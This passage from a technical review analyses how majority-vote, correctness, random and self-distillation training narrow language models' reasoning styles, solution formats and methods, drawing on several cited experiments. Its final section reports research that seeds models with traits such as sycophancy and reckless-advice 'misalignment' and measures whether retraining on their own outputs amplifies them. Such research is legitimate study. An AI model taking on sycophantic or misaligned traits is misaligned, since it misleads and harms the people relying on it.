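Sharpening could not have produced that reversal on an isolated prompt. The arithmetic experiment also used a correctness reward, so its comparison with self-distillation is limited. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not train their mixed model with a self-reward, so the predictions that follow are inferences.

Suppose the model writes several solutions to a long evaluation problem, and a program rewards every solution in the more common style. Forward reasoning succeeds 97.1 per cent of the time and backward reasoning 11.9 per cent, and these rates stay fixed. The table compares this majority reward with a reward for correctness, using β = 1 for both.

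| Forward share at the start | Correctness reward, rounds 1 to 3 | Vote on styles, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20%, 35%, 55% | 4%, 1%, under 1% |
| 48% | 67%, 82%, 91% | 25%, 11%, 4% |
| 50% | 69%, 83%, 92% | depends on chance |

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a majority-vote reward on one prompt with two equally likely answers. The expected change in their probabilities is zero, but the balance is unstable, so any small departure from 50-50 grows. The convergence theorem in *PowerFlow* (2026) assumes a single initial favourite, so it doesn't cover ties.

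If the two styles started exactly tied, the first few votes would decide which one won. If every problem were isolated from the others, forward reasoning would win on about half the problems of each type. The overall forward share on a balanced set would stay at 50 per cent, as it does when the model matches style to type, but accuracy on the short problems would stay near 80 per cent instead of approaching 100.

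In the actual experiment the model learned by type, so chance might decide which style it used for each type as a whole. If the two outcomes were independent, the model would have a one-in-four chance of matching both types to the right style and scoring near 100 per cent on the short problems. It would have the same chance of getting both wrong and scoring near 60 per cent. In the remaining half of cases, it would use one style for everything and score about 80 per cent.

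A slight initial preference for one style would make the outcome more predictable. If the model initially used forward reasoning on 55 per cent of attempts at evaluation problems and 52 per cent at inversion problems, a vote on styles would push both rates towards 100. On the short problems, accuracy would rise from about 81 to nearly 100 per cent on evaluation and fall from about 80 to the low 60s on inversion. Average accuracy would barely change, so it would hide the drop on inversion problems.

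If a model uses one style 52 per cent of the time on a problem, that style wins a 15-sample vote only 56 per cent of the time. But if many inversion problems favour the same style and training on each affects the others, these small advantages can accumulate.

Exact ties would be rare in practice. Picking styles at random for about 1,024 inversion examples typically leaves a style's share 1.6 percentage points above or below half, and self-reward could amplify that chance difference. The mixed model may have leaned towards the right styles. If it carried out each style as well as the single-style models did, its initial scores on the long problems imply that it chose the suitable style about 60 per cent of the time. In that case, even a vote on styles would have matched each type of problem to the right style.

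### Voting on answers instead of styles

Majority-vote training normally counts final answers, which changes the prediction. If the styles are tied on a long evaluation problem, about 55 per cent of solutions reach the right answer. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, each gets less than 5 per cent. The right answer would win almost every vote, and most of the rewarded solutions would be forward ones. Training would therefore favour the suitable style, much as a correctness reward does.

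This could happen even if the unsuitable style were far more common. If 90 per cent of solutions used backward reasoning, the right answer would still get about 20 per cent of the votes, against 8 per cent for each wrong one, although a vote over a small sample would sometimes favour a wrong answer. This result depends on the failed backward solutions giving different wrong answers. If they all gave the same one, it would win once backward reasoning made up more than about 56 per cent of solutions.

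Confidence rewards, such as those He and colleagues compared, would depend on how predictable each style is. The forward-only and backward-only models had almost identical average losses per token on held-out solutions (0.0858 and 0.0859), so neither style seems easier to predict overall. One style could still be easier to predict on a particular type of problem, and a confidence reward would then favour it there whether or not it led to the right answer.

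Outside this task, models rarely start out evenly split between strategies. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, identified five reasoning strategies in Qwen2.5 models by clustering their internal representations. On any one problem, a single strategy usually had most of the probability assigned to the five. When all of a model's first attempts at a problem failed, telling it to use the best alternative strategy solved more problems than giving it the same number of extra attempts with its usual one. The comparison somewhat favors the alternative, which was chosen in hindsight, but it shows that the usual strategy can be the wrong one even when the model is capable of a better one.

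A vote on strategies would reinforce the usual choice on these problems. Cui and colleagues instead trained a model with correctness rewards while prompting it to try different strategies. Without those prompts at test time, it solved 26 per cent of the held-out problems that the original model had failed 16 times in a row, compared with 17 per cent for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For 73 per cent of the problems it solved, its first correct solution used a strategy other than the original model's usual one.

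## One solution format taking over across a whole training set

In the arithmetic task, both reasoning styles survived because each suited half the problems. In other experiments, the model ended up using one solution format on nearly every problem. This looks more like a single habit spreading across the whole training set than like sharpening on each prompt. But the winning format may already have been the most common one on almost every prompt, in which case ordinary sharpening would make it universal. Or training may have strengthened the format on some prompts, and the effect may have spread through the model's shared weights to prompts where another format was more common.

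### Three formats in models trained from scratch

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew which formats each model had seen. The training data combined general mathematical text with up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million with solutions in code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million with solutions in prose.

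They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, mostly with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They rewarded correct answers throughout and never used a self-reward. They tracked the formats by counting how often each appeared in the models' answers to separate test questions.

| Model size | Solved problems in the data | Formats before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
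|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three collections | Mixed | Python functions |
| 150 million | Functions, plus tagged code repeated 4 times | 62% tagged code, 28% functions | Python functions |
| 150 million | Functions, plus tagged code repeated 8 times | Similar to the row above | Tagged code |
| 1 billion | All three collections | Mixed, with prose least common | Prose |

In the first two rows, the model was writing almost nothing but functions before it had gone through the training questions once. In the first row, accuracy also rose most steeply during this period.

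The format that was most accurate at the start usually took over. In the third row, however, tagged code took over even though functions were more accurate, and overall accuracy dropped. In the fourth, prose took over despite being rarer and less accurate than functions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at reasoning in prose, so prose may have had more room to improve during training.

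In the first row, losing the other formats slightly lowered pass@64 by the end, although majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose by about 5 per cent. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was ten times as strong, some prose answers survived and pass@64 held steady, while accuracy on single attempts was about the same. The model may have been using the minority formats to solve a few problems that it could not solve with functions.

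### What a correctness reward does to separate problems

Suppose that on one problem a format z has probability p_z, and a fraction a_z of its solutions are right. At the optimum of the regularised objective, a correctness reward multiplies the probability of every right solution by the same factor. Right solutions therefore keep their proportions relative to one another while wrong ones fade away. With a weak penalty, the format's share tends to

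p_z·a_z / Σ p·a, summed over all formats,

which is simply its share of the right solutions. If functions start at 28 per cent and are right 60 per cent of the time, and tagged code starts at 62 per cent and is right 30 per cent of the time, functions end at about 47 per cent (ignoring prose). To reach 95 per cent, functions would have to be right 42 times as often as tagged code. That would mean tagged code almost never worked.

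Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which is close to this ideal. In each round, the model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the correct ones, after removing duplicates. Three rounds produced only a modest shift towards functions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow change to restarting from the original model each round, whereas PPO keeps updating the same model.

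Repeated updates may shift the format further because a network learns "write a function" more easily than it learns which particular solutions are right. If each format's accuracy stays roughly fixed, the more accurate one keeps gaining until every solution uses it, as in the calculation for the arithmetic task. Gradient updates also reinforce common right solutions more often than rare ones, so even a correctness reward can involve some sharpening.

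The starting shares in the second row rule out the first explanation for that case, because a separate vote on format for each problem could not have made functions universal. Wherever functions are the most common format, tagged code is at most as probable. Functions have a share of only 28 per cent across all problems, so on those problems functions and tagged code can each contribute at most 28 percentage points. Prose can contribute at most 10. Functions can therefore have been the most common format on at most 66 per cent of problems.

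This does not prove that the format spread through shared weights, because a correctness reward can also promote a minority format on a single problem if that format succeeds more often. The third row is harder to explain this way. On isolated problems, the ideal correctness update only moves probability from wrong solutions to right ones, so it cannot lower accuracy. The drop must have come from interference between problems or from unstable training. Instability is plausible, since accuracy collapsed on the same data mixture and never recovered under GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

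### Python in Qwen's answers

The other well-known takeover involves Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often answers maths questions by writing Python. It can't run the code, so it also writes a predicted output. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) call this code reasoning in *Spurious Rewards*. Before they trained the model, it used code in 65 per cent of its MATH500 answers. Answers with code were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those without.

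They trained the model with GRPO on maths problems outside MATH500, using five different rewards, and compared its MATH500 answers before and after. Before training, it used code on 325 of the 500 problems and prose on the other 175. The table shows how many problems in each group had code answers after 150 steps, and the gain in accuracy after 300 steps.

| What earned the reward | Code at first and later (of 325) | Prose at first, code later (of 175) | Code overall | Accuracy gain, from 49.4% |
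|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 165 | 72 | 47% | +29.1 points |
| The original model's majority answer | 243 | 119 | 72% | +27.1 points |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 301 | 129 | 86% | +24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 268 | 142 | 82% | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 314 | 152 | 93% | +13.8 points |

(Some printed counts for the random reward do not match the paper's own totals. The table uses counts that do, and these also reproduce the reported accuracy.)

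The first row is a correctness reward. The second is a self-reward, although its majority labels stayed fixed throughout training. The third also uses the model's own answers, but picking out the wrong majorities requires knowing the right answers. The last two rewards contain no information about correctness.

Under every reward except the random one, code use jumped to about 90 per cent within 15 steps. Under the random reward it rose more slowly, to 95.6 per cent. Under the correctness reward, code use later fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. On the 103 problems where this model used prose both before and after training, its accuracy rose from 28 to 88 per cent. Code use under the majority reward was also well below 90 per cent by step 150, so neither of these two rewards produced a lasting takeover by code.

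Other models changed in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, used code in 92 per cent of its answers, but was right 40 per cent of the time with code and 62 per cent without. Both the correctness reward and the majority reward made it use code less. Across the rewards that changed its format, its accuracy rose by an average of 30.6 points, and problems where it switched from code to prose accounted for 94 per cent of that gain. It must therefore have switched on at least 29 per cent of problems.

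A vote on formats could not have done this, because starting from 92 per cent, it would have left code on at least 84 per cent of problems. But the majority reward counts final answers, and a vote on answers can favour a rare format, as in the arithmetic example. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, which started with code in 98 per cent of its answers, also used less code under these two rewards. The Llama models wrote no code before training, and random rewards generally gave them no improvement or made them worse.

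### How a random reward could favour code

Under GRPO, random rewards favour no response on average, so the expected update is zero, much as in plain copying. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a safeguard in the algorithm, makes the expected update nonzero. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by more than 20 per cent. A token with probability 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones.

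Clipping bias would be a form of sharpening without a self-reward, since it favours whatever is already likely in each context. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, code use no longer rose steadily, although some runs still improved by chance. In 2025 they called the exact mechanism an open question, but the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping bias as the explanation.

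Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping part. That comparison does not settle the question, because the ordinary part averages out to zero under random rewards while the clipping part may not. Their experiments are a stronger objection, because accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and a distilled Llama model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs) also improved under random rewards. They tracked accuracy and entropy but not code use, so their results do not show whether clipping caused the change in format.

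The accuracy gains have other possible explanations. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, and it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they found that only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. They also found that much of the improvement on MATH500 came from the model adapting to the chat template, which had lowered its score before training. Shao and colleagues raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent just by adding meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt.

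Memorisation does not fully explain the gains either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems with some checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model. At the best checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. At another checkpoint, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), treats the cause of the gains as unresolved. The increase in code use does not depend on the outcome of these disputes, which mostly concern accuracy.

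### Local favourites or a spreading format

Both teams counted formats on problems outside the training set, so the changes must have spread through shared weights in both cases. The model could have learned a general tendency to sharpen, favouring whichever format was already most common on each problem, as may have happened with the single maths problems. Or it could have learned a preference for one format, strong enough to override a different favourite on a given problem.

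Under the random reward, Qwen switched to code on 142 of the 175 problems it had first answered in prose. This rules out the possibility that Qwen strongly favoured prose on those problems and that sharpening preserved that preference.

However, the counts come from one answer per problem before training and one after. If the model had a 65 per cent chance of using code on every problem, code was the more likely format on each one and the 175 prose answers were due to chance. The results under the random reward fit this explanation well. After training, the model used code on 82 per cent of the problems it had first answered with code and 81 per cent of the others. Under the wrong-majority reward, the figures were 93 and 74 per cent, which suggests that the model's preference varied somewhat between problems.

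The decoding method also matters. If the model used greedy decoding, it wrote the 175 prose answers by choosing the most likely token at each step rather than by sampling. The switches would then look much more like one format overriding another, although sharpening the distribution over complete responses can also change a greedy answer.

Two experiments give more direct evidence that updates can spread widely. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem with a correctness reward raised its MATH500 score by 26 points. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent at any evaluation. The shared instruction evidently helped the updates transfer from meaningless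 prompts to real ones. But both results concern accuracy, and neither shows one format displacing the most common format on a particular prompt.

When Shao and colleagues rewarded any response containing the word "python", code use rose above 99 per cent within 20 steps, so the model could evidently use code on almost any problem. But such a reward would promote code even on isolated prompts where it was rare, so this result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

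The most useful measurement would be each format's rate on each problem before training. The samples may already exist, since Zhao and colleagues drew 64 answers to each test question and Shao and colleagues drew 64 to each training problem. Sorting them by problem and format would show on which problems the format that later took over was initially less common than another. For a correctness reward, researchers would also need each format's accuracy on each problem, because a minority format that succeeds more often can become the majority without any influence from training on other problems.

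A more decisive experiment would train a model only on problems where functions lead and test it on problems where tagged code leads. Tagged code should become more common on the test problems if the model had learned a general tendency to sharpen, whereas functions should if it had learned a preference for them. Researchers could run the experiment with a correctness reward and again with a vote on formats. Accuracy would not affect the reward under the vote, so a gain for functions on the test problems would be good evidence that the format itself had spread.

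## Correct but unusual solutions under self-distillation

In the format experiments, one way of writing solutions was often more accurate than another, so a correctness reward could favour it. When two methods both solve a problem, a correctness reward doesn't favour either, but self-distillation can still eliminate the rarer one, even if every training example has passed a checker.

### How a correct example favours the common method

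*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed the form of self-distillation discussed here. A copy of the model, the teacher, is given a correct attempt as a demonstration and supplies the probabilities that the student is trained to match. The teacher only rescores the student's attempts, token by token, and writes none of its own.

On science questions and tool-use tasks, the method reached an average accuracy of 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO with a correctness reward. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suspected that a model trained with the method could no longer solve a problem in more than one way, which average accuracy does not measure.

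Suppose 80 per cent of a model's correct solutions to a geometry problem use algebra and 20 per cent use a diagram. If the demonstrations are a random sample of the correct solutions, about four in five will use algebra. The teacher that scores an attempt with a diagram will therefore usually have an algebraic solution in its context, which raises the probability it assigns to algebra.

The implementation by Hübotter and colleagues differs in that, when an attempt is correct, the teacher uses that same attempt as its demonstration. This should protect correct solutions that use diagrams, but when an attempt starts a diagram and then goes wrong, the teacher would still mostly get an algebraic demonstration.

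### The optimal policy

Nicolicioiu and colleagues work out where this training would end if the teacher stayed fixed at the original model π₀. Let d be a demonstration and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀. The optimum is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(E[i(y; d | x)] / (1 + β)),

where E is the average over demonstrations and

i(y; d | x) = log(π₀(y | x, d) / π₀(y | x)).

The quantity i, called pointwise conditional mutual information, is positive if reading d makes the model more likely to write y and negative if it makes the model less likely to. Training thus multiplies each solution's original probability by a factor that depends on how much the demonstrations support that solution on average. Correctness matters only through the choice of demonstrations. When β = 0, the original probabilities cancel and the result is the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities,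 rescaled to add up to one.

If a correct solution y₁ starts out k times as likely as another correct solution y₂, their ratio at the optimum is

k · exp((E[i(y₁; d | x)] − E[i(y₂; d | x)]) / (1 + β)).

The ratio stays at k only if the demonstrations support both solutions equally. If they support the likelier one more, the gap widens.

An ideal correctness reward keeps correct solutions in their original proportions, so it would leave the ratio at k. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds for any strength of the KL penalty, so weakening the penalty doesn't raise the rarer solution's share of correct solutions.

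### A worked example

Suppose we count only correct solutions to the geometry problem and treat each method as a single response. Suppose also that a demonstration of either method triples that method's odds against the other. After reading an algebraic solution, the teacher assigns a probability of 92 per cent to algebra and 8 per cent to diagrams. After reading a diagram, it assigns 57 per cent to algebra and 43 per cent to diagrams.

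The odds of algebra over diagrams start at 4 to 1. Four fifths of the demonstrations push towards algebra and one fifth push towards diagrams, so with β = 0 the new odds are 4 × 3^(0.8 − 0.2), or about 7.7 to 1. The share of diagrams falls from 20 to 11 per cent. The table continues the calculation, using the updated model in each round as both the source of demonstrations and the teacher.

| Training | Diagrams at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
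|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, β = 0 | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Self-distillation, β = 1 | 20% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Ideal correctness reward | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under these assumptions, a method becomes more common if it produces more than half of the correct solutions. This is sharpening towards a local majority, but counting only correct solutions. A method used in 30 per cent of attempts that succeeds 60 per cent of the time will supply more demonstrations than one used in 70 per cent of attempts that succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

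The result also depends on the two demonstrations having equally strong effects. If an algebraic example raised the odds of algebra by only a fifth, while a diagram still tripled the odds of diagrams, the share of diagrams would rise slightly, to 21 per cent. A model's output might well shift more after an example it had given low probability, so whether the rare method becomes rarer is partly an empirical question.

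Real reinforcement learning also falls short of the ideal in the last row. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that follows the gradient of its expected reward. For two equally rewarded answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of their ratio grows at the rate

a · (p₁ − p₂),

where a is how far their reward exceeds the model's current average. The commoner answer therefore pulls ahead for as long as the model still makes mistakes. Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often its answer appeared in the group of samples, which removes the advantage of being common. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, likewise argue that GRPO and two related algorithms eventually concentrate on one strategy per problem. In practice, then, the contrast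 is between two methods that can both narrow a model's repertoire, and experiments have to show which does so more.

### Two rewarded regions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tried a toy problem with 100 possible actions, divided into four quarters. Only actions in the first and third quarters earned a reward. The starting policy had some probability in every quarter and slightly more in one of the rewarded ones. The teacher was the current student with extra weight on actions close to a sampled correct action.

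In the toy problem, GRPO kept both rewarded regions whenever the penalty for leaving the starting policy was above zero. Self-distillation ended up entirely in the region that started with slightly more probability, at every penalty strength tested. The formula for a fixed teacher would not predict the complete loss of the other region, but here the teacher changed with the student. More probability in one region meant more demonstrations from it, which moved still more probability there. The toy problem confirms that this feedback can continue until one region has all the probability. It does not show that language models favour responses similar to their examples, because the researchers built that preference into the teacher.

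### Paths through a graph

A larger experiment used Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt described a network of named points and asked for a path from the start to a target. Several chains led away from the start, and the points in each were named after one kind of thing, such as birds or fruits. Two chains ended at points with the target's name and two ended at distractors, so a path through the birds and a path through the fruits could both be correct. Some correct routes in the training graphs had 11 points and others had 15, which made some much easier than others.

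Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained on 16,000 graphs and compared self-distillation with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a reward for using different kinds of things from the other attempts at the same graph. They then tested the models on three sets:

- **Similar graphs**, built in the same way as the training graphs.
- **Larger graphs**, where every path had 20 points.
- **Harder graphs**, where every path had 11 points but a missing link blocked the chains to one of the two targets.

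Self-distillation did well on single attempts at the similar graphs and best of all at the larger ones. But further attempts rarely solved anything new, so its pass@k curves were almost flat. It failed completely on the harder graphs. It also used the fewest kinds of things across 64 attempts at the same graph. Plain GRPO's attempts were not very varied either, but the added reward made them considerably more varied.

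The researchers conclude that the self-distilled model had learned only the easy routes. Length alone can't explain its failure on the harder set, where every route was as short as the easy ones in training. The model must have relied on some other cue, which the experiment does not identify.

Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 graphs, or about one pass through the set, so the model can't have lost its alternative solutions through repeated training on the same graph, as the three rounds in the worked example might suggest. It must have learned a habit on some graphs and applied it to others. The formula describes one prompt at a time, but the experiment shows that a preference among correct solutions can also spread across prompts through shared weights, as format preferences seem to.

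### Science questions

The science experiments used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained two models with three random seeds each and drew 16 answers to every test question. The table gives averages over the four subjects.

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
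| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation scored higher than GRPO with one attempt but lower with sixteen. The gain from extra attempts differed most for Olmo in biology, where fifteen more attempts added 31 points under GRPO and only 3 under self-distillation. In materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo scored higher with both one and sixteen attempts.

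These results are weaker evidence about solution methods than the graph experiment is. Sixteen random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 99 per cent of the time, so a model can raise its pass@16 just by varying its answers. The flat curves show that self-distilled models kept choosing the same option, but not that GRPO had kept a second valid line of reasoning.

High token-level entropy also doesn't establish that a model finds varied solutions, because a model can phrase one idea in many ways. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token-level entropy than the GRPO models, but their extra attempts solved fewer new questions.

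### Why average accuracy can rise

A method that a model uses in a minority of its attempts often lowers accuracy on the training problems but is essential for other problems. Suppose a model tries algebra on 80 per cent of attempts and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and tries a diagram on the other 20 per cent and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is 86 per cent. If training cuts diagrams to 1 per cent of attempts, accuracy rises to almost 90 per cent, and a developer who looks only at the average sees an improvement.

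Suppose the model is then given problems that algebra can't solve, but that diagrams still solve 70 per cent of the time. If it chooses between methods as it did in training, the original model solves 14 per cent of them in one attempt and 91 per cent within sixteen. The trained model solves fewer than 1 per cent in one attempt and 11 per cent within sixteen.

The outcome would probably be different if the training set included problems that can only be solved with diagrams. All the correct attempts at those problems would use diagrams, so all their demonstrations would too, and the model would learn to use diagrams more often on them. In the arithmetic task with forward and backward reasoning, both styles survived because the training problems needed both. A method is most likely to disappear when every problem in the training set can be solved without it.

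### Are the demonstrations to blame?

If self-distillation favors common methods because they make up most of the demonstrations, then more varied demonstrations should reduce that effect. In the worked example, an even mix of algebra and diagrams would leave the odds unchanged at 4 to 1.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on the graphs, using several sets of demonstrations, from less to more diverse, made up of correct paths written by models they had trained for variety. However diverse its demonstrations, every student did well on similar graphs but had low variety and did poorly on the harder graphs. So the frequency of each method among the demonstrations can't be the whole cause.

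They also tried using three teachers at once, each with a different correct demonstration, on the science questions, and averaged the three losses. Pass@16 barely changed. This is consistent with the formula, which already averages over all demonstrations, so using three teachers only estimates that average more precisely.

The method of averaging the teachers' probabilities may matter more than the number of examples. The formula assumes a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises the student for outputs that are improbable under the teacher, so every algebraic teacher sharply lowers the probability of a diagram. The forward divergence instead penalises the student for giving too little probability to outputs that are probable under the teacher. With no additional penalty, its optimum is the ordinary mean of the teachers' probabilities. In the worked example, that would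 leave diagrams with a probability of 15 per cent after one round instead of 11.

*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) varied the divergence and the teacher while training Olmo 3 7B on the chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed with the reverse divergence, and also when the teacher was always identical to the current student. It stayed stable with a blend of the two divergences and a slowly updated teacher, the default of Hübotter and colleagues. Each setting had only one run, and stable entropy does not guarantee varied methods, as the results on the science questions showed.

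Saadi and Wang (2026) found in *One Teacher, Many Views* that replacing one valid reference solution with another could substantially change the teacher's probabilities. They showed the teacher several partial views of a reference and averaged the resulting next-token probabilities directly, which improved accuracy on mathematical and scientific benchmarks.

Self-distillation could also narrow the range of solutions a student tries by discouraging hesitation, even if its demonstrations were perfectly varied. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, describes work in which a teacher that has seen the solution gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe" because it no longer needs to search for the answer. The student still has to search, but it learns to stop hesitating and so explores fewer paths. Robert and Qader find several proposed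 remedies but no consensus on any of them.

### Five rounds without demonstrations

Correct programs can also become less varied without an informed teacher. *SPECTRUM* follows Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct through five rounds of training on its own code. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 short Python tasks and trained on all 4,656, right or wrong. Sampling slightly favoured likely tokens, so the training differed a little from plain copying, which leaves probabilities unchanged on average.

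To measure variety, the researchers drew 64 programs for each of 500 test tasks, kept the correct ones and counted how many had different structures. They ignored differences in formatting and, where safe, in local variable names. The modified procedure in the last column changes how the model generates its training programs.

| Measure | Original model | After ordinary self-distillation | After the modified procedure |
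|---|---|---|---|
| Different correct structures per task | 12.8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Share of initial variety | 100% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| Pass@1 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| Pass@64 | 72.0% | 70.4% | 72.6% |

Ordinary self-distillation made single attempts more accurate but reduced the number of tasks the model could solve within 64 attempts from 360 to 352. The modified procedure raised that number to 363. The percentages in the second row compare counts of structures. Some of the later structures may be new, so fewer than 66.4 per cent of the original ones may have survived.

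In a separate measurement with 16 samples per task, variety fell in every round of ordinary self-distillation, from 4.0 structures to 3.1. Under the modified procedure, it fell to 3.6 by the fourth round and then held steady.

Pass@k alone would not have shown much of this, because two models that are equally likely to solve a task have the same pass@k for every k, even if one always solves it with the same program and the other uses a hundred different ones. *SPECTRUM* therefore also counts the different structures among equal numbers of correct programs. Four correct programs from the original model had 3.4 different structures on average, compared with 2.9 after ordinary training and 3.1 after the modified training.

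### How the modified procedure works

The modification acts on keys and values, two sets of numbers that a language model computes for each token. Keys help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and values carry the information it takes from them. Before each round, the procedure runs the model on 50 solved tasks set aside at the start. It measures how much small changes to the keys and values in different directions would affect the model's loss on the known solutions.

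It then weakens the directions that matter least. If μ is a direction's sensitivity, scaled so that the most sensitive direction has μ = 1, the procedure multiplies activity in that direction by

1 / (1 + τ(1 − μ)).

The experiments used τ = 1, so the most sensitive direction keeps its full strength, one with half the sensitivity keeps two thirds, and one with none keeps half. The altered model writes the programs for the next round. The researchers then restore the original weights and train them on all of those programs, so the final model runs without the alteration.

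It seems important that no direction disappears completely. A control version used the same 50 solutions but removed the less sensitive half of the directions. It kept only 65.5 per cent of the initial variety, no better than ordinary self-distillation, so access to correct reference solutions can't explain the benefit. But the two versions also differed in overall strength, and the mathematics shows only that the gentler one preserves distinctions inside the altered layers. It remains unclear why this leads to more varied programs.

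Sampling more randomly is an alternative. With the higher temperature and stricter truncation of Zhang and colleagues' method, the model produced slightly more structures in 16 samples than with the modified procedure (3.7 against 3.6), but its pass@1 fell to 36.0 per cent, compared with 40.2. The modified procedure kept most of the variety while still improving accuracy.

Each procedure had only one training run, so another seed might give a different gap. The benefit was also smaller on other programming tests. On the introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges, the modified procedure's correct programs were slightly more varied when equal numbers were compared. Yet it solved fewer of these unfamiliar problems, with a pass@16 of 34.0 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for ordinary self-distillation and 41.5 per cent for the original model.

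Part of the reason may be that different program structures often implement the same algorithm. A loop and a list comprehension count as two structures even if they carry out identical steps. When the researchers compared only the programs' control flow, a coarser measure, the modified procedure's lead over the control version was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the modification preserves different ways of writing code, but much weaker evidence that it would preserve a rare method like the diagrams in the geometry example. None of the training runs in *SPECTRUM* used a teacher that reads correct demonstrations, so the paper doesn't show whether the modification would help in that case.

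## Seven personas retrained on their own outputs

The main evidence on whether a model's habits grow when it trains on its own outputs comes from Roe and colleagues. They gave each language model one of seven strong traits, then retrained it in cycles, each time on text it had generated in the previous cycle. They evaluated more than 1,000 models.

### Seeding and scoring a trait

The seven traits are bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), luck (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, misanthropy, sycophancy, pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which here began as reckless financial advice. To seed a trait, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of AI-written replies, most of them extreme examples of the trait. For each model and trait, they looked for the smallest number of replies that raised the trait score above each of five thresholds: 5, 20, 40,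 60 and 80. These numbers differed only slightly; for sycophancy, they were 2, 14, 16, 16 and 18.

GPT-4o-mini scored replies to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The questions allow the trait to appear but don't prompt for it. The questions for NVIDIA pessimism never mention the company, and GPT-4o-mini graded general caution instead. A run counts as amplification if the average score in any cycle from the fourth onwards is at least 15 points above the seeded model's, even if the score later falls back.

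There were three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The latest model answers open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model trains on the answers.
- **Synthetic-document training.** The latest model continues neutral opening lines, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", into free-form documents. A fresh copy of the initial model trains on these. Only bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism suited this format.
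- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** The model sees pairs of replies to the same prompt and learns to favour one over the other. The chosen reply comes from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. In the main version, training continues from the latest model instead of restarting.

### Copying without selection

Under supervised fine-tuning, most scores held steady or fell. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new samples per cycle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did become more superstitious, but with 26 seed examples its superstition score dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Results were steadier with 250 or 1,000 samples per cycle. The bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

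Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4 per cent. The trait was bliss in five of these, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two. The clearest cases were with Qwen3-32B, where the trait grew when each model learned from 30 documents but held steady or faded when it learned from 50.

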